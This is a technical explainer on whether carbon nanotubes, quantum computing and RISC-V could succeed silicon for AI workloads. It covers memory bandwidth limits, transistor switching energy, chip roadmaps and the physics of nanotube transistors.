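# Quantum computing, carbon nanotubes and RISC-V as successors to silicon for AI

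## The three candidates and what an AI workload asks of a chip

Nearly all artificial intelligence runs on silicon chips. For decades those chips improved mainly because manufacturers kept shrinking the transistor, the electrical switch that digital circuits are built from. Shrinking has become harder and more expensive, and researchers have been looking for other ways to increase computing power. Three candidates come up often. Quantum computing stores information in quantum systems instead of ordinary bits, and needs its own algorithms. Carbon nanotubes, cylinders of carbon one or two nanometres across, could replace silicon inside the transistor. RISC-V (pronounced "risk five") is a published list of processor commands that anyone may build a chip around without paying a licence fee.

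Quantum computing, carbon nanotubes and RISC-V are not mutually exclusive, and RISC-V does not compete with silicon, since practically every RISC-V processor is a silicon chip. How much each could do for AI depends on which part of the computer it changes and on what takes up AI programs' running time.

### Transistors, gates and instructions

A transistor has a channel that can carry current and a control electrode whose voltage switches that current on or off. Chips contain two types of transistor. An n-type transistor conducts when the voltage on its electrode is high, which stands for 1, and a p-type transistor conducts when the voltage is low, which stands for 0.

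A logic gate is a handful of transistors that turn one or more input bits into an output bit. The NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. With enough NAND gates, an engineer can build any logical function, including the adders and multipliers that do a chip's arithmetic.

CMOS (complementary metal–oxide–semiconductor) is the standard way of building such gates, and it pairs every n-type transistor with a p-type one that receives the same input. In a CMOS NAND gate, the p-type transistors can connect the output to the power supply and the n-type ones can connect it to ground. Whatever the inputs, exactly one of these routes conducts. Apart from some leakage, the gate draws current only while switching, which is a large part of why a chip can hold billions of transistors without overheating.

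One level up is the program, which the processor receives as a long string of numbers that stand for simple commands, such as adding two values or fetching one from memory. The instruction set architecture (ISA) is the list of commands a processor accepts, together with the binary code for each. It leaves the circuit design open, so Intel and AMD can make quite different processors that run the same programs because both use the x86 instruction set. RISC-V is also an instruction set, but its specification is an open standard. The specification can't run programs itself, and RISC-V International, which maintains it, compares it to a dictionary.

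### Three different layers

Engineers often draw a computer as a stack, with the physical device at the bottom and the algorithm at the top. *ASCAC Subcommittee on Future High Performance Computing Capabilities* (Sarkar, 2017), a presentation to science advisers of the US Department of Energy, reproduces a version by Thomas Conte and colleagues that shows how far up the stack each new technology requires changes. New transistors change only the bottom two levels, device and logic, so programmers don't need to know about them. Quantum computing changes every level, including the algorithm. RISC-V changes the instruction set, a single level in the middle, so a company that moves to it from x86 has to recompile its software but can keep the same algorithms and transistors.

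Shalf (2020), in *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law*, sorts the options similarly, along three axes: more specialised chip designs and packaging, better materials and transistors, and new models of computation. Nanotubes belong on the second axis and quantum computing on the third. Shalf insists that quantum computers will complement digital ones, not replace them, because they suit only a limited set of problems and would be no good for tasks such as word processing. RISC-V has no obvious place on any axis, but it fits best with specialised design, since an open instruction set may help people build new chips, even though it doesn't make a chip faster by itself.

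The three candidates belong to different layers of a computer, so one machine can use more than one of them. *Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors* (Hills, Lau and colleagues, 2019) describes a nanotube processor that ran RISC-V programs.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network passes lists of numbers through many layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a large table of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and then applies other operations that need less computation. Multiplying many lists by the same table at once is a matrix multiplication. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) counts the operations in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and finds orders of magnitude more in matrix multiplication than in everything else. This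 is why the industry builds AI accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) that devote much of their area to matrix multiplication.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights performs about 2N operations per token. Training takes about 6N operations per token, according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook How To Scale Your Model. The extra 4N comes from working backwards through the network after each prediction. At every layer, the computer does one more matrix multiplication to find how the error depends on the weights, and another to find how it depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs to continue to the layer before.

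Meta trained its LLaMA-3 model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists the same figure. The rule ignores attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones, but this only becomes a large share of the work when the text is very long. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token, N counts the weights in use, although the memory still has to hold all of them.

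Generating text has two phases that place very different demands on the chip. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt in one pass, much as it processes text in training. In the second, called decode, it generates its answer one token at a time and must finish each token before starting the next. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again, along with the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for every token so far that saves the model from recomputing them. Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that no GPU or TPU had yet been designed only for running language models, and that existing designs are poorly suited to decode.

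### Memory-bound and compute-bound

How badly they fit is something one can calculate. The key quantity is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves:

arithmetic intensity = operations performed ÷ bytes moved

A chip has a matching ratio, which is its peak operations per second divided by the bytes per second its memory can deliver. *All About Rooflines*, another chapter of How To Scale Your Model, compares this ratio with the program's intensity. If the intensity is higher, the arithmetic units limit the speed and the program is compute-bound. If it is lower, the arithmetic units wait for data and the program is memory-bound. Its speed is then the memory bandwidth multiplied by the intensity, no matter how fast the arithmetic units are.

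Patel and Singh list Nvidia's B200 accelerator at 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with 192 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes per second. It can therefore perform about 280 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 GB. To produce one token for one user, the chip reads all 140 GB, which takes 17.5 milliseconds, and performs 140 billion operations, which takes about 0.06 milliseconds. The intensity is 1 operation per byte, far below the 280 needed to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. Memory bandwidth thus limits the chip to about 57 tokens a second for that user, however fast its arithmetic is.

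Serving many users together helps a lot, because the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for everyone's next token. The intensity of the multiplication roughly equals the number of tokens in the batch. *All About Rooflines* puts the crossover at about 240 tokens for one of Google's TPUs and about 300 for Nvidia's H100. Training and prefill usually handle more tokens than that at once, so they tend to be compute-bound. Storing the weights in one byte each while still computing in 16 bits lowers the TPU's crossover to 120.

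But the key-value cache limits batching. Each conversation has its own cache, which users can't share, so attention stays memory-bound at any batch size. The caches also take up memory. For LLaMA-3 70B, Patel and Singh calculate that a conversation of about 4,000 tokens needs 1.3 GB and one of 128,000 needs 42.9 GB. About 280 of the shorter conversations would need around 360 GB, nearly twice the B200's memory, before counting the weights.

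The imbalance has been growing for years. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Nvidia responded with the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the earlier H100 but more memory (141 GB instead of 80) and more bandwidth (4.8 trillion bytes per second instead of 3.35). A successor to silicon with faster-switching transistors would speed up arithmetic, but that would do almost nothing for the single user described above unless the new technology also made the memory faster or brought it closer to the processor.

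### Traffic between chips

Large models don't fit on one chip, so operators split them over several, which have to exchange results over links much slower than each chip's own memory. *All About Rooflines* gives the example of two TPUs sharing a single matrix multiplication. Each chip does half of the multiplying and sends its partial sums to the other over a link that carries 45 billion bytes per second, about one eighteenth of the chip's memory bandwidth. Increasing the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) adds arithmetic but no more partial sums, so the chips stay busy only if the width is above roughly 8,750. GPT-3's width of 12,288 is above the threshold for this hardware, while Google's smaller Gemma 27B falls below it at 4,608.

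During decode, the messages between chips are small and frequent. Ma and Patterson argue that the delay before each message arrives then matters more than how many bytes per second the link can carry. Either way, once chips spend more time exchanging data than calculating, doubling their number less than doubles the speed.

### Amdahl's law

The general rule behind these cases goes back to the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a job one leaves alone soon dominates. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

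1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

times faster. Suppose arithmetic takes 60% of a program's time and a new chip does arithmetic ten times faster. The program speeds up by 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2 times. If the arithmetic took no time at all, the gain would still be only 2.5 times.

The formula assumes that the parts of a job run one after another, but AI accelerators usually fetch the next data while they compute on the last. The total time is therefore close to whichever of the two takes longer, and speeding up the other gains almost nothing. For a single user on the B200, tenfold faster arithmetic would leave the speed at 57 tokens a second, while tenfold faster memory would raise it to about 570.

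### Four meanings of "more compute"

More computing power for AI can mean faster chips, less energy per operation, a lower cost per operation, or more chips. A technology can improve one of these without improving the others. A nanotube chip might use less energy than a silicon one but still cost more. RISC-V might make a chip cheaper to design without reducing its energy use. A quantum computer might need far fewer steps to solve some problems but take much longer on each step.

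Even with silicon, high speed can require many chips. The company Groq keeps all of a model's weights in small, very fast on-chip memory. Patel and Singh report about 300 tokens per second per user for a 70-billion-weight model, about ten times the speed of an H100. But each chip holds only 230 MB, so the model needs around 576 of them, in nine racks.

Mamaluy and colleagues compare energy use at three levels. In their simulations, one switching event in a state-of-the-art silicon transistor uses 30 to 50 attojoules (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules). One multiplication and addition requires thousands of these events plus the wiring between them, and uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules, where a picojoule is a million attojoules. A whole GPU or TPU system uses 10 to 100 picojoules per operation, much of it to move data. A better transistor reduces the switching energy and a good part of the energy for each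 multiplication and addition, but it can't reduce most of the energy used by the whole system.

A chip's cost per operation depends on the speed it reaches in practice, which can be well below its rated speed. AMD's MI300X is rated at 1,307 trillion operations per second and has a street price of $15,000 to $20,000, compared with about 990 trillion and $25,000 to $30,000 for the H100. At rated speeds, the AMD chip costs less than half as much per operation. In the independent tests that Patel and Singh cite, however, it reached only about 620 trillion, mostly because its software was less mature. The H100 typically reaches 80 to 85% of its rated speed, according to *All About Rooflines*, so AMD's advantage in cost per operation shrinks to roughly 15 or 20%. Any new kind of chip will also start with immature software.

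The number of chips depends on factories, money and electricity as much as on design. Ma and Patterson point out that power often limits what a data centre can hold, so reducing the energy each chip uses can allow more chips in the same building. Memory is the other constraint. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency, which expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that began in 2025 to last at least until the end of 2027. Most AI accelerators use these stacked memory chips beside the processor. An accelerator with better transistors would face the same shortage if it used the same memory.

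## How far silicon can still improve, and how long a new device takes to reach production

A chip technology that needs ten years to reach production has to beat the silicon available then, not today's. How good that silicon will be depends largely on how much energy a transistor needs to switch, because heat and power already limit how many transistors a chip can use at once.

### Where the switching energy goes

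To change a logic gate's output from 0 to 1, the circuit has to charge up everything connected to that output, meaning the control electrodes of the next transistors and the wires that lead to them. Together these behave like a capacitor. If its capacitance is C and the supply voltage is V, it takes a charge of CV to fill, and the power supply spends CV² pushing that charge through V volts. Half of this ends up stored on the capacitor, and the p-type transistors turn the other half into heat on the way. When the output returns to 0, the n-type transistors drain the stored half to ground, where it also becomes heat. A full cycle therefore costs

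switching energy = C × V²

Mamaluy and colleagues calculate a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads for a state-of-the-art silicon transistor. At 0.7 volts, a typical supply voltage today, this capacitance gives an energy of 64 × 0.7² ≈ 31 attojoules, the lower end of the 30 to 50 attojoules given earlier. The upper end allows for stray capacitance around the gate.

Charging the wires takes about as much energy as charging the transistor gates. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the capacitance of on-chip wiring at around 2 picofarads per centimetre, a figure that barely changed between 2007 and 2022. They estimate that Nvidia's H100 charges roughly 240 nanometres of wire for each transistor it switches. That length has a capacitance of 48 attofarads, slightly less than that of the gate itself. A better transistor reduces the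 wiring energy only if it runs at a lower voltage or allows shorter wires.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

Switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage is the best way to save energy. Until the mid-2000s manufacturers did this with every generation, using a method that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. Halving all the dimensions and the voltage cuts the switching energy eightfold. Four times as many transistors, each switching twice as fast, then fit in the same area and draw the same power as before. Supply voltages fell from 5 volts to about 1 volt during that period, but in the twenty years since they have fallen only to about 0.7 volts.

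The obstacle is heat, or more exactly the random thermal motion of electrons. A transistor that is off has an energy barrier in its channel. Some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get over it, and their share falls exponentially with the barrier's height, as exp(−E/kT), where E is the height, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. The gate voltage raises or lowers the barrier, at best by one electronvolt per volt. To change the current tenfold, the gate voltage therefore has to change by at least

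(kT/q) × ln 10 ≈ 60 millivolts at room temperature

where q is the charge of the electron. Real transistors need slightly more, because the gate never controls the channel perfectly.

Lowering a chip's supply voltage slows its transistors unless designers also lower the threshold, the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on. But lowering the threshold by 180 millivolts multiplies leakage by 1,000, so a chip that lost 1 watt to leakage would then lose a kilowatt, even when idle.

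Ho and colleagues collect several estimates of how low the voltage could go in practice. The theoretical minimum is 36 millivolts, but at that voltage an "on" transistor carries only about four times the current of an "off" one. Studies of multiplier circuits found the lowest total energy near 0.2 volts, because below that the circuit runs so slowly that the extra leakage outweighs the switching energy saved. Another analysis puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, which would cut today's switching energy by only about half. Conventional nanotube transistors face the same 60-millivolt limit, though they may get closer to it at small sizes.

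### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that any device, whether or not it uses transistors, must release at least kT ln 2 of heat when it erases one bit of information. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.003 attojoules. A modern transistor uses 10,000 to 17,000 times as much energy each time it switches.

Ordinary digital logic can't close most of that gap, because a bit with so little energy would flip at random. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second, so it has about 1.5 × 10²⁰ chances of an error every second. The exponential formula gives about 600 errors a second with a barrier of 40 kT, and less than one in the lifetime of the universe with 100 kT. Mamaluy and colleagues therefore take 100 kT, about 0.4 attojoules, as the practical floor, which is roughly a hundredth of today's switching energy. They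 add that neural networks tolerate some errors and could work below that floor. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information, which reversible computing tries to avoid.

### The roadmap to 2038

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or node, after a length. The nodes after 3 nm and 2 nm are A14, A10 and A7, for 14, 10 and 7 ångströms (1.4, 1.0 and 0.7 nm). No part of the transistor has the length in the node's name. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, from the newsletter Always Be Curious, calls the names industry marketing and recommends looking at two real dimensions instead. Gate pitch is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next. Cell height is the height of a standard cell, a ready-made block that designers use to build logic. Multiplying the two shows how much area a given circuit needs.

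The newest chips use gate-all-around transistors, which split the channel into thin horizontal sheets and wrap the gate around each one. The previous design, the FinFET, used an upright fin as the channel, with the gate on three sides. Surrounding the channel completely gives the gate better control when the channel is short. According to *The near-term logic technology roadmap* from imec, a Belgian research institute that develops future manufacturing processes with the major chipmakers, the gate-all-around design should last at least three generations.

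Imec's 2026 roadmap keeps gate-all-around transistors through the A10 node and ends with A3 around 2038 (Shilov, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, 2026). TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) gives the dimensions. A14, due in 2028, has a gate pitch of about 45 nanometres and a cell height of about 115. The pitch is 42 from A10, around 2030, until after 2035. A3 has a pitch of 39 and a height of 50. Pitch multiplied by height therefore falls from about 5,200 square nanometres to 1,950, which raises density about 2.7-fold in ten years. Doubling every two years, as in the best-known version of Moore's law, would raise it 32-fold.

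Almost all of that gain comes from cell height, and much of it depends on the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), in which the n-type transistor sits on top of the p-type one, or the other way round. Stacking them removes the gap between them that now takes up part of every cell, as imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* explains. The expected date for CFETs keeps getting later. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* puts the first ones in 2028, and its *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* puts them around 2032. The June 2026 roadmap gives about 2033. In November 2026 imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, put commercial use at 2036, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). No manufacturer has announced a date for mass production.

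Forecasts of when transistors would stop shrinking have also been unreliable. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reported that the industry's 2015 roadmap had concluded that shrinking them would no longer be worthwhile by 2021. Shrinking continued after 2021, but the roadmap correctly predicted that manufacturers would turn to stacking.

### IBM's Nanostack

The most publicised stacked design is Nanostack, which IBM (2026) announced in June as the first chip technology below 1 nanometre, at the 0.7 nm node. IBM bonds two wafers together with a thin oxide layer between them, which puts n-type and p-type transistors at different levels, staggered like bricks. Each type can then use the channel material that suits it best. IBM reports nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, almost twice the density of the 2 nm chip it presented in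 2021.

In its announcement, IBM projects up to 50% more performance or 70% greater energy efficiency than its own 2 nm node. The two figures describe different operating points, so a single chip would not achieve both at once (The Next Web, 2026). IBM Research's *What is a nanostack?* instead gives the energy figure as 70% less consumption. A chip that is 70% more efficient does 1.7 times as much work per joule and uses 41% less energy for the same work, whereas 70% less consumption would mean 3.3 times as much work per joule. The announcement's wording is safer to use.

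IBM's researchers estimate a larger gain for AI in *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip*. An accelerator would go from 1,500 trillion operations per second to about 9,000, and training a frontier model would take a couple of weeks instead of three months. It's hard to see where the factor of six comes from. Twice the transistors at 1.5 times the speed would give a factor of three, and only if the power supply and cooling could keep up. Training would speed up sixfold only if memory and the links between chips improved to match. IBM does report a 40% improvement in the density of SRAM, the fast on-chip memory, which has hardly shrunk in recent generations.

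So far, IBM has demonstrated the bonding, the use of different channel materials and a working inverter, the simplest logic gate. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has made a larger CFET test circuit, with about 1,000 transistors, according to TrendForce. IBM sees a path to production in five years at the earliest. Before then it needs a bonding layer that conducts heat better, ways of inspecting buried transistors, and design software for stacked circuits. Heat may be the hardest problem, because two layers of transistors produce more of it in the same area, and the heat from one layer has to pass through the other.

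### Thinner wires

Smaller transistors need thinner wires, which have higher resistance. Halving a wire's width and thickness quadruples its resistance per unit length, and copper's resistance rises even more than that. Once a copper wire is narrower than about 40 nanometres, the distance an electron normally travels between collisions, electrons frequently collide with its surfaces. Copper also needs a lining to keep it from leaking into the surrounding insulator, and the lining takes up space without carrying much current. Higher resistance slows signals because the delay grows with resistance times capacitance.

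Narrow copper wiring is already a problem at today's sizes. Wccftech lists a minimum wiring pitch of 24 to 26 nanometres for the 2 nm generation, while Nanostack needs less than 18. One remedy, backside power delivery, moves the power lines to the underside of the chip and leaves more room for signal wires on top. Another is to replace copper in the narrowest wires with metals such as ruthenium or molybdenum, which lose less of their conductivity when thin and need little or no lining.

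A more distant option for chip wiring is niobium phosphide, which carries much of its current along its surfaces and so loses less conductivity when thinned. SciTechDaily's *Stanford Scientists Discover a Material That Could Revolutionize Computer Chips* (2026) describes ribbons 5 to 6 nanometres wide and 1.5 nanometres thick that conduct better than copper of similar size. So far these ribbons exist only in the laboratory, while a typical chip contains about 100 kilometres of wiring.

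### How much room is left

Ho and colleagues combine the energy of switching and wiring into one estimate. For each four-bit operation they count

energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × V²)

"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives each input a range, because the best achievable values are unknown, and draws thousands of random combinations. For example, an ideal chip might switch 30 to 3,000 transistors per operation and run at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. A multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits, so dividing by 16 gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations per joule, about 200 times what the H100 achieves. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five either way, so the likely improvement over the H100 is roughly 40-fold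 to 1,000-fold.

Much of this improvement depends on changes the industry doesn't expect soon. The model allows voltages as low as 0.1 volts and gate pitches as small as 2.5 nanometres, with wires shortening in proportion. The industry forecast that Ho and colleagues cite for 2037 has 0.6 volts and a pitch of 38 nanometres, which is close to imec's figure for 2038. Putting the forecast voltage and pitch into the formula, with today's wire capacitance and 300 switches per operation, reduces the gain over the H100 to about tenfold. Even that gain assumes transistors that use far less energy than any on the roadmap.

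GPU energy efficiency has historically doubled every 2.7 years. At that pace, counting from the H100's launch in 2022, silicon would reach its limit in about nine years (the early 2030s) if it has room for a tenfold gain, or in about 21 years (the early 2040s) if it has room for a 200-fold gain.

The US Department of Energy wants a 100-fold improvement in the energy efficiency of microelectronics within a decade and 1,000-fold within two. Mamaluy and colleagues similarly argue that improving the digital switch alone can't achieve this. They favour analog circuits, which need far fewer switching events per multiplication.

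Their figure for today's accelerators, 10 to 100 picojoules per operation, is higher than the 0.7 implied by Ho and colleagues' numbers for the H100 because Ho and colleagues divide the chip's power by its peak speed, which few programs reach. For the single user in the previous section, a B200 produces 57 tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model. If the chip drew its full rated 1,000 watts, each operation would use about 125 picojoules. For that user, keeping the arithmetic units supplied with data would save far more energy than switching to any transistor on the roadmap.

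### Better chips and more chips

AI's computing power has grown much faster than any of this would suggest, mostly because companies have bought more hardware. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the B200, announced in 2024, performs 2,250 trillion, a sevenfold increase in four years, or about 1.6-fold a year. But the B200 is two large chips in one package and is rated at 1,000 watts, compared with the A100's 400. Performance per watt improved 2.9-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year, which matches the 2.7-year doubling time.

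The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If the average installed chip improved as fast as Nvidia's leading models, the number of chips grew about 1.4-fold a year and their total electricity use about 1.8-fold. This split is rough, since old chips stay in service for years. But growth at this rate can't go on for decades, because ten more years would multiply the electricity use by about 300. A more efficient transistor would help only once it was mass-produced.

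### From laboratory to factory

New transistor designs have typically taken a decade or more to get from the laboratory to mass production, even when they kept silicon as the channel material.

| Change | Early laboratory device | Demonstration closer to a product | First volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-k metal gate | mid-1990s | 2003 (Intel) | 2007 (Intel) |
| FinFET | 1989 (Hitachi) | 1999 (Berkeley) | 2011 (Intel) |
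| Gate-all-around | 1988 (Toshiba) | 2015–2017 (IBM) | 2022 (Samsung) |
| CFET | 2020 (imec) | 2023 (imec) | 2033–2036 (expected) |

The high-k metal gate was a change of materials. By the early 2000s the layer of silicon dioxide between gate and channel was only about five atoms thick, and electrons were tunnelling through it. Hafnium-based insulators can be thicker for the same electrical effect, which stopped most of the leakage, but they worked poorly with the existing gate material, so Intel had to replace that too. imec's *CFET to complete the nanosheet family in the logic technology roadmap* gives the two dates for the CFET. In 2020 imec built the first such devices on a full-size wafer, at a relaxed pitch of 90 nanometres, and in 2023 it reached 48 nanometres.

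After a new device first enters production, it can still take years to become widespread. TSMC began making gate-all-around chips in volume only in late 2025, and IBM Research expects widespread use of 2 nm chips closer to 2030. The Japanese start-up Rapidus, which is commercialising IBM's 2 nm technology, has made working gate-all-around transistors. But Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, reports that the company has trouble turning them into memory cells and may miss its 2027 target for mass production. An SRAM cell usually contains six very small transistors that have to match closely, and a processor needs hundreds of millions of these cells, so a process that makes good individual transistors can still fail to produce working memory.

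Gallium arsenide failed to replace silicon in computers, although electrons move through it about six times as easily. Engineers were building integrated circuits from it by the mid-1970s, and the supercomputer designer Seymour Cray chose it for the Cray-3. His company installed only one, in 1993, and went bankrupt in 1995. Gallium arsenide had no natural oxide that insulated well, its slow p-type transistors made CMOS-style circuits unattractive, and its wafers were small, brittle and expensive, while silicon kept improving. It found a large market in lasers and in radio amplifiers for mobile phones, where silicon performs badly. Marc Heyns of imec expected something similar of any successor to CMOS. In *What Comes Next*, he compares such a successor to the transistor, which coexisted with the vacuum tube for a long time, each with its own uses.

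The lead a new transistor needs is more fairly judged against silicon's improvement as a device than against the improvement of whole GPUs. GPUs will be 13 times as efficient in a decade if they keep doubling their efficiency every 2.7 years, but much of that improvement comes from circuit design techniques that would also work with a different transistor. IBM projects a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency for a node that might reach production ten years after its 2 nm chip. If silicon improves by that much, a laboratory transistor that uses a tenth of silicon's energy today could still be about six times as efficient as silicon after a decade of development, while one that uses half would be only about 1.2 times as efficient.

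## How a carbon nanotube transistor works and why it could beat silicon

A carbon nanotube transistor is built like a silicon one, except that its channel is one or more nanotubes. They run between two metal contacts, the source and the drain, and a thin insulator separates them from the gate. IEEE Spectrum's *How We’ll Put a Carbon Nanotube Computer in Your Hand*, an article by members of a Stanford team, gives two rules of thumb for a good channel. It should carry a lot of current, which makes circuits fast, and it should be thin, so the gate can control it easily. In silicon these goals conflict, because the surfaces of a very thin layer impede the current. A nanotube is about one nanometre thick and still conducts well.

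### Metal or semiconductor

A nanotube is a sheet of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms in a honeycomb pattern, rolled into a seamless cylinder. To specify a tube, one picks two equivalent atoms on the flat sheet and rolls it until they coincide. The route from the first atom to the second takes n steps in one direction of the honeycomb and m steps in another, 60 degrees away. Each step is 0.246 nanometres long, so

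diameter = 0.246 × √(n² + nm + m²) ÷ π nanometres

The same two numbers determine whether the tube is a metal. An electron behaves as a wave, which must join up with itself after one trip around the tube. In graphene, only one wave pattern and its mirror image let electrons carry current without first gaining energy. The phase of this wave moves forward by a third of a cycle with each of the n steps and back by a third with each of the m steps, so the wave joins up only if n − m is a multiple of 3. The tube is then metallic. Otherwise it is a semiconductor with a band gap, the minimum energy needed to free an electron to carry current.

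About a third of all possible carbon nanotubes are metallic, and the rest are semiconductors. A (12,0) tube is metallic, for example, while a (13,0) tube, less than a tenth of a nanometre wider, is a semiconductor. A gate can't switch metallic tubes off, so manufacturers have to remove them or design around them.

The narrower a semiconducting tube is, the further its waves are from the pattern that conducts freely, and the larger its band gap. Bharadwaj, Thovelil and colleagues (2025), in *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era*, give the approximate formula

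band gap ≈ 0.77 ÷ diameter

with the gap in electronvolts and the diameter in nanometres. The (13,0) tube is 1.02 nanometres wide and has a gap of 0.75 electronvolts, compared with 1.12 for silicon. They recommend diameters of 0.9 to 1.3 nanometres for logic. Current has trouble getting from the metal contacts into much narrower tubes, and much wider ones leak when they are off.

### Crossing the channel

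In a silicon crystal, vibrating atoms scatter electrons in every direction. In a nanotube, an electron can move only forwards or backwards, and most vibrations have too little momentum to reverse its direction. At low voltages, it typically travels more than a micrometre before anything turns it around, about a hundred times the length of a 10-nanometre channel. Physicists call this movement without scattering ballistic transport.

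A ballistic tube still has a resistance of at least 6,450 ohms, because electrons must squeeze from a wide metal contact into the tube's two conducting paths. Scattering also returns at higher voltages, because an electron that gains about 0.16 electronvolts can set off a stronger vibration of the carbon atoms, which often sends it backwards. Bharadwaj and colleagues estimate that this limits a tube to 25 to 30 microamperes, and tubes with very good contacts reach 15 to 20. Matching silicon's current, about a milliampere or more per micrometre of transistor width, therefore takes 50 to 200 parallel tubes per micrometre.

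The electrons also enter the channel at about 400 kilometres per second, four times as fast as in a silicon FinFET. At that speed they cross 10 nanometres in 25 femtoseconds (25 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds).

### Controlling a short channel

The gate turns the transistor off by raising an energy barrier, but the voltage on the drain pulls down one end of that barrier. The drain's influence fades over a distance called the scale length. If the gate is only a few scale lengths long, it starts to lose control of the barrier and the transistor leaks. In a thinner channel, every part is close to the gate, so the scale length is shorter and the gate can be shorter too.

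Chipmakers have been thinning silicon for this reason, but electrons and holes (the positive charges that carry current in p-type transistors) move much less easily through very thin silicon. Their mobility, which measures how fast they move in a given electric field, is below 300 square centimetres per volt-second in silicon fins less than 3 nanometres thick. Researchers have measured mobilities of more than 2,500 in nanotubes.

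Once the gate is about 5 nanometres long, electrons begin to tunnel straight through the barrier however well the gate controls it, which limits how much thinness can help.

### What improves and what doesn't

Switching energy depends on voltage and capacitance, and nanotubes can reduce both. If a channel carries more current, designers can lower the voltage and still charge the next gate in time. Capacitance falls because the transistor's gate is shorter and can sit further from the contacts, a flat row of tubes has less stray capacitance than tall silicon fins, and strong transistors let the design software choose smaller logic gates. A nanotube also has few electron states to fill, which limits its own capacitance to about 390 attofarads per micrometre of length, even with an extremely thin insulator.

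But a better channel alone can't get below the 60-millivolt limit. Some experimental designs do, using a source that filters out the most energetic electrons. The small band gap is also a disadvantage. A strong field near the drain can pull electrons across the gap, which lets current leak through when the transistor should be off.

### The tenfold projection

Accounts of nanotube computing often predict a tenfold improvement in energy-delay product (energy per operation multiplied by time per operation). The Stanford team's article gives this figure without specifying a manufacturing node or the silicon transistor used for comparison. Physics Today's *Production of carbon nanotube microprocessors gets scaled up* (2019) makes the much stronger claim of "nearly a factor of 10" in energy efficiency alone.

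Hills, Bardon and colleagues (2018) did the main calculation behind the number in *Understanding Energy Efficiency Benefits of Carbon Nanotube Field-Effect Transistors for Digital VLSI*. They laid out processor cores with millions of transistors and their wiring, then simulated them with nanotube transistors and with silicon and silicon-germanium FinFETs. The nanotube cores ran about three times as fast and used about a third of the energy, a ninefold gain in energy-delay product. The comparison was at the 7 nm and 5 nm nodes, according to Hills's doctoral thesis, *Energy-efficient digital VLSI using carbon nanotube field-effect transistors* (2018).

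The study doesn't rest on one fixed supply voltage. It holds leakage and power density to the same limits for both technologies and picks the design with the best energy-delay product for each. In a typical comparison the nanotube circuit runs at a 20% lower voltage with 25% more current and half the capacitance. These three changes are enough to reproduce the result roughly:

energy: 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 of silicon's

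delay: 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 1.25 = 0.32 of silicon's

The delay formula divides the charge (capacitance times voltage) by the current that supplies it. Multiplying 0.32 by 0.32 gives about a tenth. This calculation is for transistors better than any that existed. With the contact resistance researchers had already achieved for 9-nanometre contacts, the gain fell to sixfold.

Projections of gains this large predate the 2018 study. *Digital VLSI logic technology using Carbon Nanotube FETs* (2009) projected a 20-fold gain for ideal circuits at the 16 nm node. In *Carbon Nanotube Circuits*, Wei, Shulaker and colleagues cite another 2009 projection, that a carbon nanotube multi-core processor at the 11 nm node would run five times as fast as a silicon one for the same power. They wrote that the projected benefits required a density of 200 tubes per micrometre, when the best aligned arrays had 55.

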